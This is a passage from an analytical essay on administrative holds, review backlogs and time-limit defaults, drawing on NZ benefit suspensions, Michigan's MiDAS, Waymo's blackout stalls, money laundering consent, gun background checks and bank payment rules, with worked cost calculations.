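Britain's immigration tribunal receives appeals faster than it closes them. According to figures on the immigration law website EIN, it received 32,000 appeals between October and December 2025 and closed 14,000, leaving 139,000 open. At that pace it would need about two and a half years to clear the open cases even if no more arrived. The appeals it concluded took 58 weeks on average, but while the queue is growing, that average understates the wait for someone who appeals today.

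### New Zealand's benefit reviews

In 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) stopped payments to people who had returned their review forms on time, because its staff had not yet dealt with the forms.

The reviews come from the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025*, which became law five weeks after its introduction. Since March 2026 MSD has had to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. They include the Supported Living Payment, for people with serious health conditions or disabilities, and the Accommodation Supplement, which helps with housing costs. Work and Income's *Mandatory Review for Supported Living Payment*, guidance from the ministry's benefits service, sets out the procedure:

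1. MSD notifies the client at least 20 working days before the review date.
2. The client confirms the details that MSD holds or corrects them. MSD may then ask for more information.
3. MSD decides whether the client still qualifies and at what rate, which completes the review.
4. If the client has not responded by the review date, payments stop. If eight more weeks pass without a response, MSD cancels the benefit.

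These steps don't cover clients who respond on time but are still waiting for a decision on the review date. Under the Act, MSD must suspend payments if the beneficiary "fails to comply", and someone who has answered every question by the deadline has complied. MSD suspended some of these clients' payments anyway. *What’s going on at the MSD?* (Oliver, 2026) quotes a ministry manager's explanation that "some responses were not fully processed before their expiry date".

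The most likely cause is that the suspension step checked whether the review was complete, when it should have checked whether the client had responded. It would then have treated clients whose forms were still unread as if they had sent nothing. When it introduced the bill, the New Zealand Government (2025) said that automated decision-making would administer parts of the reviews.

The Act allows a client with a good reason up to 20 extra working days, and MSD need not complete a review if its automated system suffers a disruption in the 20 working days before the deadline. The Act has no equivalent exception for a shortage of staff, so a client could lose her income because of a backlog of paperwork at MSD. A suspension also stops nearly all of a client's other assistance, apart from certain payments for children.

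The backlog began with a bad forecast. According to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the ministry planned about 330,000 reviews a year and expected a third of the people who responded to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* adds that officials had expected most online reviews to need little or no staff time, but clients submitted only about 46% of reviews online.

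MSD's announcement does not give its weekly staff capacity, but a simple calculation shows how much the forecast mattered. The calculation assumes that reviews fall due evenly through the year, every client responds, only reported changes need staff time, and MSD had exactly enough staff for the changes it expected.

| Per week | As planned | As it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews due | 6,350 | 6,350 |
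| Share reporting a change | 33% | 80% |
| Cases needing staff | 2,120 | 5,080 |
| Cases staff can handle | 2,120 | 2,120 |
| Growth in the backlog | 0 | 2,960 |

If clients returned their forms two weeks before the review date, staff would start missing review dates once the backlog exceeded two weeks' work, or about 4,240 cases. It would reach that size in the second week. Even with 50% more staff than the plan required, the backlog would grow by about 1,900 cases a week.

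MSD did better than this, so it must have had spare capacity or moved staff from other work. By 10 September it had carried out about 137,000 reviews, roughly 5,000 a week. It had cleared the backlog in mid-August after assigning more resources, but by then the backlog had led to wrongful suspensions for 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary payments. The two groups overlap, so the total is at most 14,450 people, or about one for every ten reviews.

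Some of these people had their payments restored before the next one was due and lost nothing. Arrears averaged NZ$140 for people on supplementary payments and NZ$390 for those on main benefits, where the maximum was close to NZ$3,000. MSD has paid the arrears, but Waatea News notes that the law provides no compensation for what people went through while they waited.

The suspensions probably made the backlog worse. The PSA's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a statement by the main public-sector union, quotes the ministry's review as finding that automatic emails warning of suspension led more clients to get in touch while staff were already overloaded. A software patch had also disrupted email alerts about new correspondence, which MSD says added to the work. Suspensions caused by a backlog can lengthen it, because people whose payments stop will contact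 the agency, and answering them takes staff away from the forms.

The union blames job cuts, which it puts at more than 700 roles, or almost 10% of the ministry's workforce, while MSD blames its forecast. The cuts may well have removed spare capacity that would have eased the problem, but if the number of cases needing staff was 2.4 times the forecast, restoring those jobs would have closed only a small part of the gap.

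For some time nobody knew how many people the backlog had affected. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Parliament he was confident that processing delays had not cost any beneficiary a payment. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reported that he apologised the following week. MSD staff had to check about 51,000 client files individually to produce the figures. If the software had recorded "no response", "response incomplete" and "response not yet read" as separate reasons for suspension, a single database query could have produced them. The software could also have blocked any suspension with the third reason.

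The same law caused another mistake that extra reviewers would not have prevented. MSD wrongly suspended Winter Energy Payments, which help with heating bills, for 16,270 pensioners and veterans because the legislation omitted an intended exemption. A staff member queried one of these suspensions on 30 April, two days after the payments began, but senior managers did not learn of the full problem until 13 August. Until then, staff who asked were correctly told that the system was working as the law required.

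### A threshold that rises with the queue

The pricing formula leaves out one cost of a hold, the longer wait it causes for cases that arrive later. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for an AI system that can either give its own answer or send the question to a congested group of experts. It should defer when

probability of error × cost of an error > marginal cost of deferral

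The cost of deferring a case to a reviewer is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue one case longer. This total rises as the queue grows, so the system needs a higher probability of error before it defers.

Their experiments set the cost of a wrong answer at 1, a review at 0.25 and each round of waiting at 0.03 per case. One question arrived in each round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case before the next round, so they could review only about a third of the questions. The queue could hold eight. In the last round, when no more questions will arrive, the extra cost of a deferral is just the new case's own wait, and their formulas give these thresholds:

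| Cases already waiting | The system defers if the probability of error is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 8 | Never, because the queue is full |

The thresholds are at least as high in earlier rounds, because a deferral may then delay later questions too.

The system's error rate has to be estimated from the questions it defers, because only those get expert answers. If a few early results make the system look more accurate than it is on one type of answer, it stops deferring that type and the estimate is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues' method avoids this by assuming the worst plausible accuracy until enough expert answers have come back. A benefit agency has the same problem if it learns about errors only from payments it has held, and the random checks of confident approvals described earlier would also help the agency.

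They tested the method with small language models on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions. Each model answered a question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence score. On the mathematics questions, a rule that treated this score as the probability of being right did about as well as the new method. On the medical questions, the score was almost useless. Even when all 20 answers matched, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%. Measured against the best possible policy, the rule's excess losses on these questions were 20 to 65 times those of the best version of the new method. Accounting for the queue also generally reduced losses greatly when the experts were slow enough for one to form.

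The study used real questions but simulated the queue, assuming that experts never made mistakes and that every case had the same penalty for waiting. An agency would have to allow for reviewers' errors and for households that can't wait.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, had already proposed a similar rule for social media. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly send a post for review if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. This overloads reviewers when many borderline posts arrive together. When few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post for review only if the weighted loss a review could prevent exceeds the estimated loss from the extra delay.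 They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

They proved that relying on software alone, or sending every post to reviewers, can produce losses that grow at least in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. Under their rule, losses grow only with the square root of that time.

The two methods differ in ways that matter for benefits. Lykouris and Weng's controls both which cases join the queue and which one a reviewer takes next, while Saketos and colleagues' controls only which cases join. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software also provisionally keeps or removes each post until a reviewer reaches it. If the provisional decision in a benefits system is to keep paying, as it was at first in HMRC's second Child Benefit exercise, a longer queue costs the agency money but the family still gets paid while it waits.

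### Letting riskier cases through on busy days

A rule that depends on the length of the queue will approve some payments on a busy day that it would have held on a quiet one. With the thresholds above, a case with a 50% chance of error gets a review if no other cases are waiting, but not if three are. Two people with identical files can therefore be treated differently because of the date. A fraudster who understands the rule could also fill the queue with doubtful claims and then submit the one he wants approved.

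A fixed threshold also treats people unequally, because a claimant whose file is held may wait a day when reviewers are free and two months when they are busy. For a modest payment that someone lives on, approving more readily when staff are busy is usually sensible, because a long hold does more harm than a short one. The case is much weaker for a large payment that the agency could never recover. A designer can set an amount or risk level above which a person always reviews the case, keep some reviewers free for those cases, and limit how many doubtful payments go out unreviewed each week.

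The rule is dangerous to copy unchanged for adverse actions. Once Saketos and colleagues' queue is full, the system has to act on its own answer, even when its confidence is low. If that answer is "suspend the tenant's benefit", a staff shortage leaves her without money. When the queue is full, the system should instead block the suspension and keep her payments going, with the agency bearing the cost of the delay, whereas New Zealand's process did the reverse.

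An agency can also shorten the queue by adding reviewers. When reviewers are only just keeping up, a small increase in capacity can greatly reduce delays. In the M/M/1 example, raising the reviewer's capacity by about 4% lowers her utilisation from 99% to 95% and cuts the average hold from five days to one. When demand is more than double the forecast, as in New Zealand, a small increase only slows the growth of the backlog. New staff also need training, which takes experienced reviewers away from cases, and an agency may postpone difficult checks to suit the staff it has, as HMRC did with its temporary workers.

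Triage shortens the wait for some people by lengthening it for others. To minimise the total harm from waiting, reviewers should first take the cases where each hour of review prevents the most daily harm. A hold that does £10 of harm a day and takes 20 minutes to settle should come before one that does £15 a day and takes an hour, because an hour spent on cases like the first prevents £30 of daily harm.

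The UK Parliament's *Response to Wendy Chamberlain MP* (2026), a letter about assessments of whether illness limits a claimant's ability to work, shows the drawback of triage. The Department for Work and Pensions puts new claims ahead of routine reassessments, and it paused referrals for the latter when new cases surged in late 2024. The surge still created a backlog among people who had asked for a reassessment themselves. Some of them had presumably become more ill and were waiting for more money. An agency using triage should therefore set a maximum wait for every group.

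Slower intake works for checks that the agency itself decides to start. HMRC later capped the number of new Child Benefit enquiries it opened each week. The drawback is that some ineligible people are paid for longer before anyone looks at their cases. An agency can't slow intake of new claims in the same way, because refusing a person's form doesn't reduce her need for money. New Zealand's ministry had little freedom to slow down because the Act fixed the deadline for each review, although the government could have added exceptions by regulation.

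Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, faced a backlog of applications about manufacturing standards. It extended 6,258 existing clearances by two years, so manufacturers did not lose their approval while they waited. The extension covered only clearances under international recognition agreements and those for non-sterile active ingredients, because extending every clearance might also have left the most dangerous factories unchecked.

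### Hundreds of holds at once

Queueing formulas usually assume that cases arrive independently, but a single fault can trigger hundreds of holds within minutes. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), a car would also occasionally request a "confirmation check" before going ahead.

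A request like this is a deferral, and it puts crossing the junction on hold while the car waits. On an ordinary day, a few cars asking for confirmation cause little trouble. During the blackout, requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them, the company told Smart Cities Dive. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening, had its cars pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed the service on Sunday afternoon.

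Average utilisation does not show how long requests will wait during a surge. Suppose ten remote operators take 30 seconds to answer each request and are idle most of the day. If 300 cars request help within the same minute, the last one waits about 15 minutes. By then the stopped cars may have blocked other traffic, including other Waymo cars that then need help themselves.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) calls the size of the outage and the number of dark signals the main contributors to the city's gridlock. A blackout on that scale would have caused serious congestion without any driverless cars, so the explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much the cars added. The company also said that its cars "successfully" handled 7,000 dark signals. That figure presumably counts individual crossings, and it gives no failure rate without the number of crossings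 that went badly or how long cars waited for an answer. Waymo's account agrees with the outside reports on the central point, that its cars stopped partly because of the backlog of requests.

Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to its current scale (Hoodline, 2025). By then it had between 800 and 1,000 cars in the city. Asking a human was a cautious default for a small fleet, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars requested confirmation at once and the operators' capacity had not kept up.

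The company responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can proceed more decisively at dark signals. The same approach suits any group of holds with a common cause. If a database outage stops 5,000 benefit payments, one manager can decide to send them all at last month's amount, which is far quicker than having reviewers open each file. The software has to group holds by cause as they arrive and give somebody the authority to release a whole group. That authority needs a limit, since one mistaken decision would affect all 5,000 people.

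The cars also needed a better place to wait for an answer. Waiting an hour does little harm if the car is parked, but even a minute is unsafe in the middle of a junction. A car that is likely to need help should therefore request it before entering the junction, or pull over first.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in more gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events. After the blackout, Jeffrey Tumlin, a former head of the city's transport agency, had raised the harder case of a major earthquake in which even more driverless cars are on the streets and all of them fail at once.

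## Deciding what happens when time runs out

Reviewers will sometimes be late, however well an agency plans its staffing, so every hold needs a time limit and a stated result that takes effect as a deemed decision if nobody has decided by then. The four main options for that result are shown here for the tenant's £400.

| Result on expiry | What happens to the £400 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The agency pays it | The agency may never get it back |
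| Refuse | The tenant gets nothing unless she appeals | She goes without because a reviewer was late |
| Escalate | A named senior official has to decide within a further fixed time | The official falls behind too |
| Interim relief | The agency pays some or all of it while the review continues | She may have to repay money she has spent |

If the designer chooses none of these, the tenant's money stays where it is, which for her is the same as a refusal. The expiry rule hardly matters while reviewers keep up, but once they fall months behind, it determines the outcome of most cases. In New Zealand's backlog, people lost payments through a deemed refusal that nobody seems to have chosen. Escalating a case to a senior official only postpones the choice, because the designer must still decide what happens if that official runs out of time.

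The software also has to record whose turn it is to act. One clock should run from the day a question reaches the tenant until she replies, and a second from her reply until the agency decides. A missed deadline on her side may mean that she has something to hide or that she never saw the question, but a delay by the agency is not evidence about her.

### Michigan's ten-day questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud. In October 2013 it opened a computer system called MiDAS, which compared what employers reported paying with what claimants had declared. A federal judge set out the procedure in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan:

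1. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. She had 10 days to answer if she dealt with the agency online, or 14 days on paper.
3. If she did not answer in time, the system recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.
4. She then had 30 days to appeal. If she did not, the agency demanded the overpayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. It could take the money from her tax refunds and wages.

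Claimants who replied could also be found to have committed fraud, because some of the multiple-choice answers produced that finding even if the claimant wrote that she had made an honest mistake. The agency's earlier questionnaire had warned people what would happen if they failed to reply. The new one left the warning out, although a consultant had advised the agency to make sure nobody thought the form was voluntary.

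Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and gave her ten days to answer. She says she did not see it, and admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. The agency took almost thirteen months to act on her silence and faced no consequence for the delay. It found that she had committed fraud by failing to respond, and added a penalty of $28,380 to an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

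Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires went to her old address. She accepted that she should have updated her address and that she had misreported her earnings, though she said the misreporting was a mistake. The agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, and several of its letters came back marked undeliverable while it was doing so. A returned letter is good evidence that the person has not had a chance to answer, so it should pause the deadline for responding until somebody reaches them another way.

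The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the old ones. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the computer alone had made 40,195 of the unappealed findings, and that reviewers reversed 85% of them. They also reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public (2016) covered.

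The 85% includes people who answered the questionnaire, so it is not the error rate of the silence rule alone. A reversal also did not necessarily mean the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most people whose cases were reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. An unanswered form is especially poor evidence of intent, and a finding of intent made the debt five times as large.

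An interim count from Michigan shows how often fraud findings were wrong because time ran out. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff had overturned 6,872 findings from the group with some human involvement. Of these reversals, 72% came from averaging wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, about 500 cases, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision. The software could have caught those 500 by reopening a case whenever a late reply came in.

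The agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million. In October 2022 the state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The suit concerned the seizure of pay, tax refunds and other assets, which the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes as wrongful. According to Bridge Michigan, a judge gave final approval in January 2024, and about 3,200 people were to share the money. That averages $6,250 each before legal fees.

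Cahoo's own case was less successful. In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. These plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and it had sent notices and offered appeals before it took any money. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. People cannot appeal a finding they have not heard of, so a procedure can fail the people it is meant to protect and still let the agency escape liability.

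It is reasonable for silence to have some effect, because otherwise a dishonest claimant could block any enquiry by ignoring it. HMRC's revised Child Benefit procedure at least responds in stages, while Michigan went straight from ten days' silence to an accusation. It would have been safer for Michigan to try a second means of contact, then decide on the evidence it had without drawing a conclusion about intent.

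### Deemed consent for suspected money laundering

Under British money laundering law, the default is the opposite, and a transaction can proceed if the authorities don't reply in time. A bank that suspects it is handling the proceeds of crime may commit an offence if it goes ahead. It can protect itself by asking the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent, which officials call requesting a defence against money laundering. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it doesn't reply by then, the law treats it as having consented.

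If the agency refuses, a moratorium holds the transaction for another 31 days while investigators decide whether to freeze the money. To extend it, they must persuade a judge that they are investigating diligently and need more time. Even with extensions, the moratorium cannot exceed 217 days. The bank's suspicion is enough for the initial hold, but the moratorium requires a decision by the agency and an extension requires a court's approval, so longer holds require more evidence.

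In 2018–19, the National Crime Agency took just over five days on average to reply and processed 70 applications to extend a moratorium, according to Radmore's *NCA publishes 2019 SARs report* (2019). The agency's *SARs Annual Report 2019* (2019) shows that it initially refused 1,332 requests and later granted 17 of them (1.3%) during the first moratorium. The extra time rarely reversed a refusal, but it did allow investigators to act on new cases. Of the refusals, 459 concerned people or money not already under investigation, and those led to the freezing of £32.3 million.

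Requests then grew from fewer than 35,000 in 2018–19 to more than 83,000 three years later, according to Comsure's *NCA wants to lower the bar for reporting STRs*. In 2022–23 the agency received 74,431 requests, granted 16% and refused 3%, according to Macfarlanes' *Suspicious activity reports*. About 60,000 were neither granted nor refused. Presumably banks withdrew some of these and the agency closed others as incomplete, but silence was probably still the most common form of consent. For 2023–24, Clifford Chance's *NCA Annual Report Highlights Key SAR and DAML Trends for 2023-2024* (2025) reports more refusals and wider use of extensions.

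Deemed consent protects innocent customers from an overloaded agency. Their transactions may still be stuck for days or weeks, and the bank generally cannot tell them why because doing so could alert a launderer. A customer who does not know about the hold cannot supply the invoice that would end it, so the time limit is almost their only protection. A wrong approval mainly harms the victims of whatever crime produced the money, who may lose their best chance of recovering it.

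The agency can limit that harm by using its seven days to first pick out the most serious requests, a few hundred each month. This quick sort helps victims more than working through every request in order of arrival. But when a request expires, nobody can tell whether an official reviewed it and had no objection or never opened it. The software should record these as different outcomes, even though they have the same legal effect.

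### A gun sale after three business days

American law also lets a gun sale go ahead when the FBI has not finished checking the buyer. A licensed dealer must ask the FBI whether the buyer has a record that bars him from owning a gun, and most answers come within minutes. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) explains that a dealer who has not received a denial may hand over the gun after the third business day. The dealer may also choose to wait.

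In 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, bought a gun under this rule and used it to murder nine Black worshippers at Emanuel A.M.E. Church in Charleston, South Carolina. The law barred him from having a gun, but the FBI had not obtained the relevant record within three days (Time). A judge who heard lawsuits over the FBI's handling of the check noted that the system received about 22,000 inquiries a day in 2014 (quoted in Charles 2019).

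The FBI keeps working on a check after the deadline passes. If it finds a disqualifying record after the dealer has handed over the gun, it notifies the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), whose agents are supposed to retrieve the gun. In 2023, the FBI sent ATF 3,139 late denials that might require a retrieval, out of 116,587 total denials. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites at least 4,112 such referrals in 2022. In the busy years of 2020 and 2021, 11,564 barred buyers got guns before the FBI completed their checks, according to NBC News' *The FBI didn’t finish over 1 million gun background checks in time*.

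These counts miss the checks that the FBI never finishes. Everytown's *Close the Charleston Loophole*, from another group that favours stricter laws, uses FBI data to give yearly averages for 2015 to 2019:

| Checks per year, 2015–19 average | |
|---|---|
| Not finished within three business days | 284,386 |
| Finished later, within 90 days | 76,693 |
| Of these, sales to barred buyers | 4,059 |
| Still unfinished at 90 days, so the FBI deleted them | 207,693 |

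At least 5.3% of the late checks that the FBI finished had ended in a sale to someone barred from buying a gun, while it denied only 1.3% of the checks it resolved immediately. A delay is therefore a warning sign in itself, since an old arrest or an unclear court record often causes it. Checks for domestic violence convictions can be slow because staff may have to establish how the offender and the victim were related. Between 2006 and 2015, 30% of denials for such convictions came after the third business day. Everytown counts about 18,000 people who could legally have taken a gun home by then, and Time reports that 6,780 guns went to such buyers.

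The earlier argument for counting an agency's silence in the person's favour depends on the agency bearing the loss. A late benefit review costs the state an instalment, but a late gun check can lead to the death of someone who had no part in the sale and cannot appeal. NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects to the word "loophole" because checks continue for up to 90 days and ATF collects the gun if the buyer turns out to be barred. It is right about the procedure, but retrieval is a poor remedy because the buyer is armed in the meantime. ATF referred 2,128 retrieval cases to its field offices in 2023, and a referral does not mean that agents recovered the gun.

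The case for some limit is still strong. There was one known sale to a barred buyer for about every 70 late checks, so most of the people waiting were probably entitled to buy. Records are also wrong fairly often. In 2023 the FBI overturned 6,263 of the 22,615 denials that buyers challenged, most commonly because fingerprints showed that the record belonged to somebody else. Without a time limit, a buyer whose name matches someone else's record could wait forever because a court never answers the FBI's letter.

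By Everytown's count, 22 states have changed the three-day rule. Virginia allows five days and California up to 30, while dealers in Colorado, Oregon, Utah and Washington have to wait until the check is complete. In 2022, Congress extended the federal limit to as many as ten business days for buyers under 21. A bill described in Congress.wiki's *Enhanced Background Checks Act of 2025* (2025) would lengthen the wait more generally and change how buyers can petition for a review, but it has not advanced since it was introduced that June.

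How much a ten-day limit would help depends on how many late checks finish between the third and tenth days, which neither Everytown's averages nor the FBI's report shows. Nearly three quarters were still open after 90 days, so a longer wait would have changed nothing for most of them unless the FBI also got its records faster. Where the possible harm is a death, it is better to escalate when time runs out. The sale stays on hold, a named official has to chase the missing record, and the buyer gets a quick hearing at which the government must either produce evidence or let the sale go ahead.

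### Extra days for a suspicious payment

In October 2024, Britain gave banks a limited power to delay payments. Banks must normally carry out a customer's payment by the end of the next business day, which is often too little time to stop a fraud in which the customer has been deceived into sending the money. A minister hoped the extra days would help banks reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell", according to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*.

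A bank may now take up to four business days in all to make a payment, as Foot Anstey's *HM Treasury publishes final draft of payment delay legislation* explains. To do so, it must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the first business day after the order, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It must also need the time to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, such as the police. The delay may last no longer than those enquiries require.

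A bank therefore gets no extension just because its fraud team was busy on the first day. This rule is a useful model for other holds because it stops staff shortages from prolonging customers' delays. The bank must also tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any interest and charges she incurs because of it (Financial Institutions News, *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October*, 2024). Unlike a customer whose payment is held because of a money-laundering request, she can help the bank determine whether the payment is fraudulent.

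The regulations set no default for when the extra time runs out, so the bank has to decide whether to make the payment. A customer still under the fraudster's influence may insist on paying. There seem to be no published measurements of how much fraud the extra days have stopped or how many honest payments they have delayed. To find out, a bank would need to record what it learned on each day of the delay and how many payments it eventually stopped.

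### Provisional credit

When an American bank customer reports that money has left her account by mistake or through theft, delay favors the bank, because she is without the money while it investigates. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits that advantage by giving the bank 10 business days to determine whether there was an error. The bank can take up to 45 days from her report if it first puts the disputed amount back in her account, according to America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*.

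If $600 disappears from a customer's account, the bank can investigate for ten business days before crediting her. It can take longer without any evidence against her, but it must first credit her with $600, or $550 if it has reason to think the transfer was unauthorised, since the rules on customer liability then let it withhold $50. She can spend all of the credited money, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*.

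Some cases have longer deadlines. The credit is due within 20 business days for new accounts, and the full investigation can last 90 days for debit card purchases or transfers from abroad, as Kern explains in *Regulation E Length of Investigation*.

The rule also handles a customer's silence better than Michigan did, because it doesn't treat silence as evidence against her claim. A bank may ask her to confirm a telephone report in writing. If the bank doesn't receive her letter within 10 business days, she can lose the provisional credit, but the bank must still investigate. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, states in its official interpretation that the bank may not wait for the letter before it starts.

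Interim relief has the same drawback as benefits continued pending appeal. If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back, perhaps after the customer has spent it. The bank has to explain the result in writing within three business days and offer the customer the documents it relied on, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. The rule also depends on enforcement. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks that went past ten days and gave the credit late or not at all, but it does not give a rate. Software can enforce the deadline better than a policy manual if it posts the credit automatically on the tenth day unless someone records a lawful reason not to.

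### Setting the limit

A designer can set the limit with the same comparison that gave the threshold for holding, made one day at a time. Holding a payment for another day is worthwhile if

h·L·(1 − r) > q·d

Here *h* is the chance that the day's review will show that the payment is wrong, *q* is the chance that the person waiting is entitled to it, and *d* is the harm this one day does to her. As before, *L* is the payment and *r* is the share of a wrong payment that the agency can recover. The cost of the review drops out, as it did for Child Benefit.

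The left side usually shrinks as days pass because reviewers settle the easy cases first. Meanwhile, the daily harm tends to rise. Suppose the tenant's agency looks back at 100 held payments of £400 and finds that 40 were wrong. Each wrong payment the agency releases costs it £300 after recoveries, and most of these households owe rent on the fourth day.

| Day of hold | Wrong payments found | Entitled people still waiting | Harm to each that day | Loss prevented | Total harm |
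|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 60 | £10 | £4,800 | £600 |
| 2 | 10 | 36 | £10 | £3,000 | £360 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | £15 | £1,500 | £330 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | £50 | £600 | £750 |
| 5 | 1 | 12 | £20 | £300 | £240 |

Waiting for the first three days prevents more harm than it causes. Waiting a fourth day causes £150 more harm than it prevents, and a fifth day recovers only £60 of that loss, so the limit should be three days.

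When the limit expires, 24 payments are still open and nine of them (37.5%) are wrong, barely less than the 40% on the first day. The agency is almost as unsure as when it started, but another day of review is unlikely to settle the matter. Releasing all 24 is clearly better here than refusing them. Release would cost the agency £2,700, while refusal would deprive 15 entitled people, a harm of £15,000 at the £1,000 assumed earlier for each wrong refusal.

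The daily test can set the limit too early if information arrives in batches. If employers' replies came in on the fifth day and exposed four wrong payments instead of one, waiting that day would prevent £1,200 of losses and cause £240 of harm. That gain would more than cover the fourth day's net loss, so the limit should be five days. The designer should therefore add up the losses prevented and the harm caused under each possible limit, and choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

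For a gun sale, *L* has to include harm to other people, so even a small chance of finding a disqualifying record can justify a long hold. But if nobody is looking for the record, *h* is zero, so waiting doesn't protect anyone.

The agency can estimate these figures from the dates on old cases, provided it keeps reviewing at least a sample of payments after releasing them. Otherwise it cannot know what further review on the fourth and fifth days would have found. It should also count harm in calendar days, because households need food at weekends too. In England, a three-working-day hold that starts on the evening before Good Friday lasts a week.

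An agency with a backlog often needs a shorter time limit, though it will be tempted to ask for a longer one. If nobody will open the tenant's file for three weeks, a 40% chance of error is too low to justify holding her payment, so the agency should pay her on the first day and review the file when it can.

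## Approving by default and containing the loss

Paying applicants on the first day and reviewing their files later can be the better default where delay does permanent damage, even though the agency will pay some people who don't qualify. A late payment doesn't undo an eviction, and a café that closes because it can't pay three weeks' wages may not reopen when its loan comes through. If 95 of every 100 applications are genuine, holding them all also makes 19 honest applicants wait for each wrong payment the hold prevents. An agency that pays first can still try to recover wrong payments.

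A held payment stays in the agency's account, so the hold itself limits the loss. An agency that pays by default has to limit its losses in other ways.

| Control | How it limits the loss | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Nobody gets more than a set amount before a check | One person applies under several names |
| Cap on the total | Unchecked payments stop at a set sum | Honest people who apply late have to wait |
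| Staged payments | The agency pays part at once and the rest after a check | The first part is too small to live on, or the rest goes out unchecked |
| Cheap checks before payment | Software compares the application with records that somebody already holds | The records are out of date or unavailable |
| Recovery afterwards | The agency reclaims what it paid wrongly | The recipient has spent or hidden the money |

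With both caps in place, a designer can work out the most the agency could lose before it pays anyone.

### How a card network stands in for a bank

Card networks have long approved some purchases without checking with the customer's bank, a practice called stand-in processing. Normally, when a customer taps her card, the network passes the request to the bank that issued it, which checks her account and replies within seconds. If the bank's computers are down or too slow, the network can respond instead, under limits the bank set in advance. It might approve small purchases in shops but refuse cash withdrawals and any card on its list of stolen cards. The network keeps a running total for each card, and when the bank's computers are working again, it sends a record of every approval so that the bank can charge its customers. The bank generally bears the loss if an account turns out to be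 empty.

Suppose a bank has 500,000 cards in circulation and lets the network approve up to £150 a day on each. The bank's computers fail for four hours.

| What customers do during the outage | Amount |
|---|---|
| All 500,000 cards reach their limit | £75 million |
| One card in ten reaches its limit and the rest go unused | £7.5 million |
| One customer in ten spends £30 | £1.5 million |
| The bank cannot collect 1% of that £1.5 million | £15,000 |

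The maximum exposure is £75 million, but the bank's expected loss is closer to £15,000. Refusing every purchase would avoid that loss but turn away 50,000 customers, some of them at a pharmacy or a petrol station. A £3 million cap on total spending would cut the maximum by 96%, and few customers would notice it on an ordinary day, when their combined spending would reach only half the cap. The designer also has to check when the running totals reset. If they reset at midnight and the outage runs from 10 pm to 2 am, customers can spend £300 on each card and, without a cap on the total, the maximum doubles.

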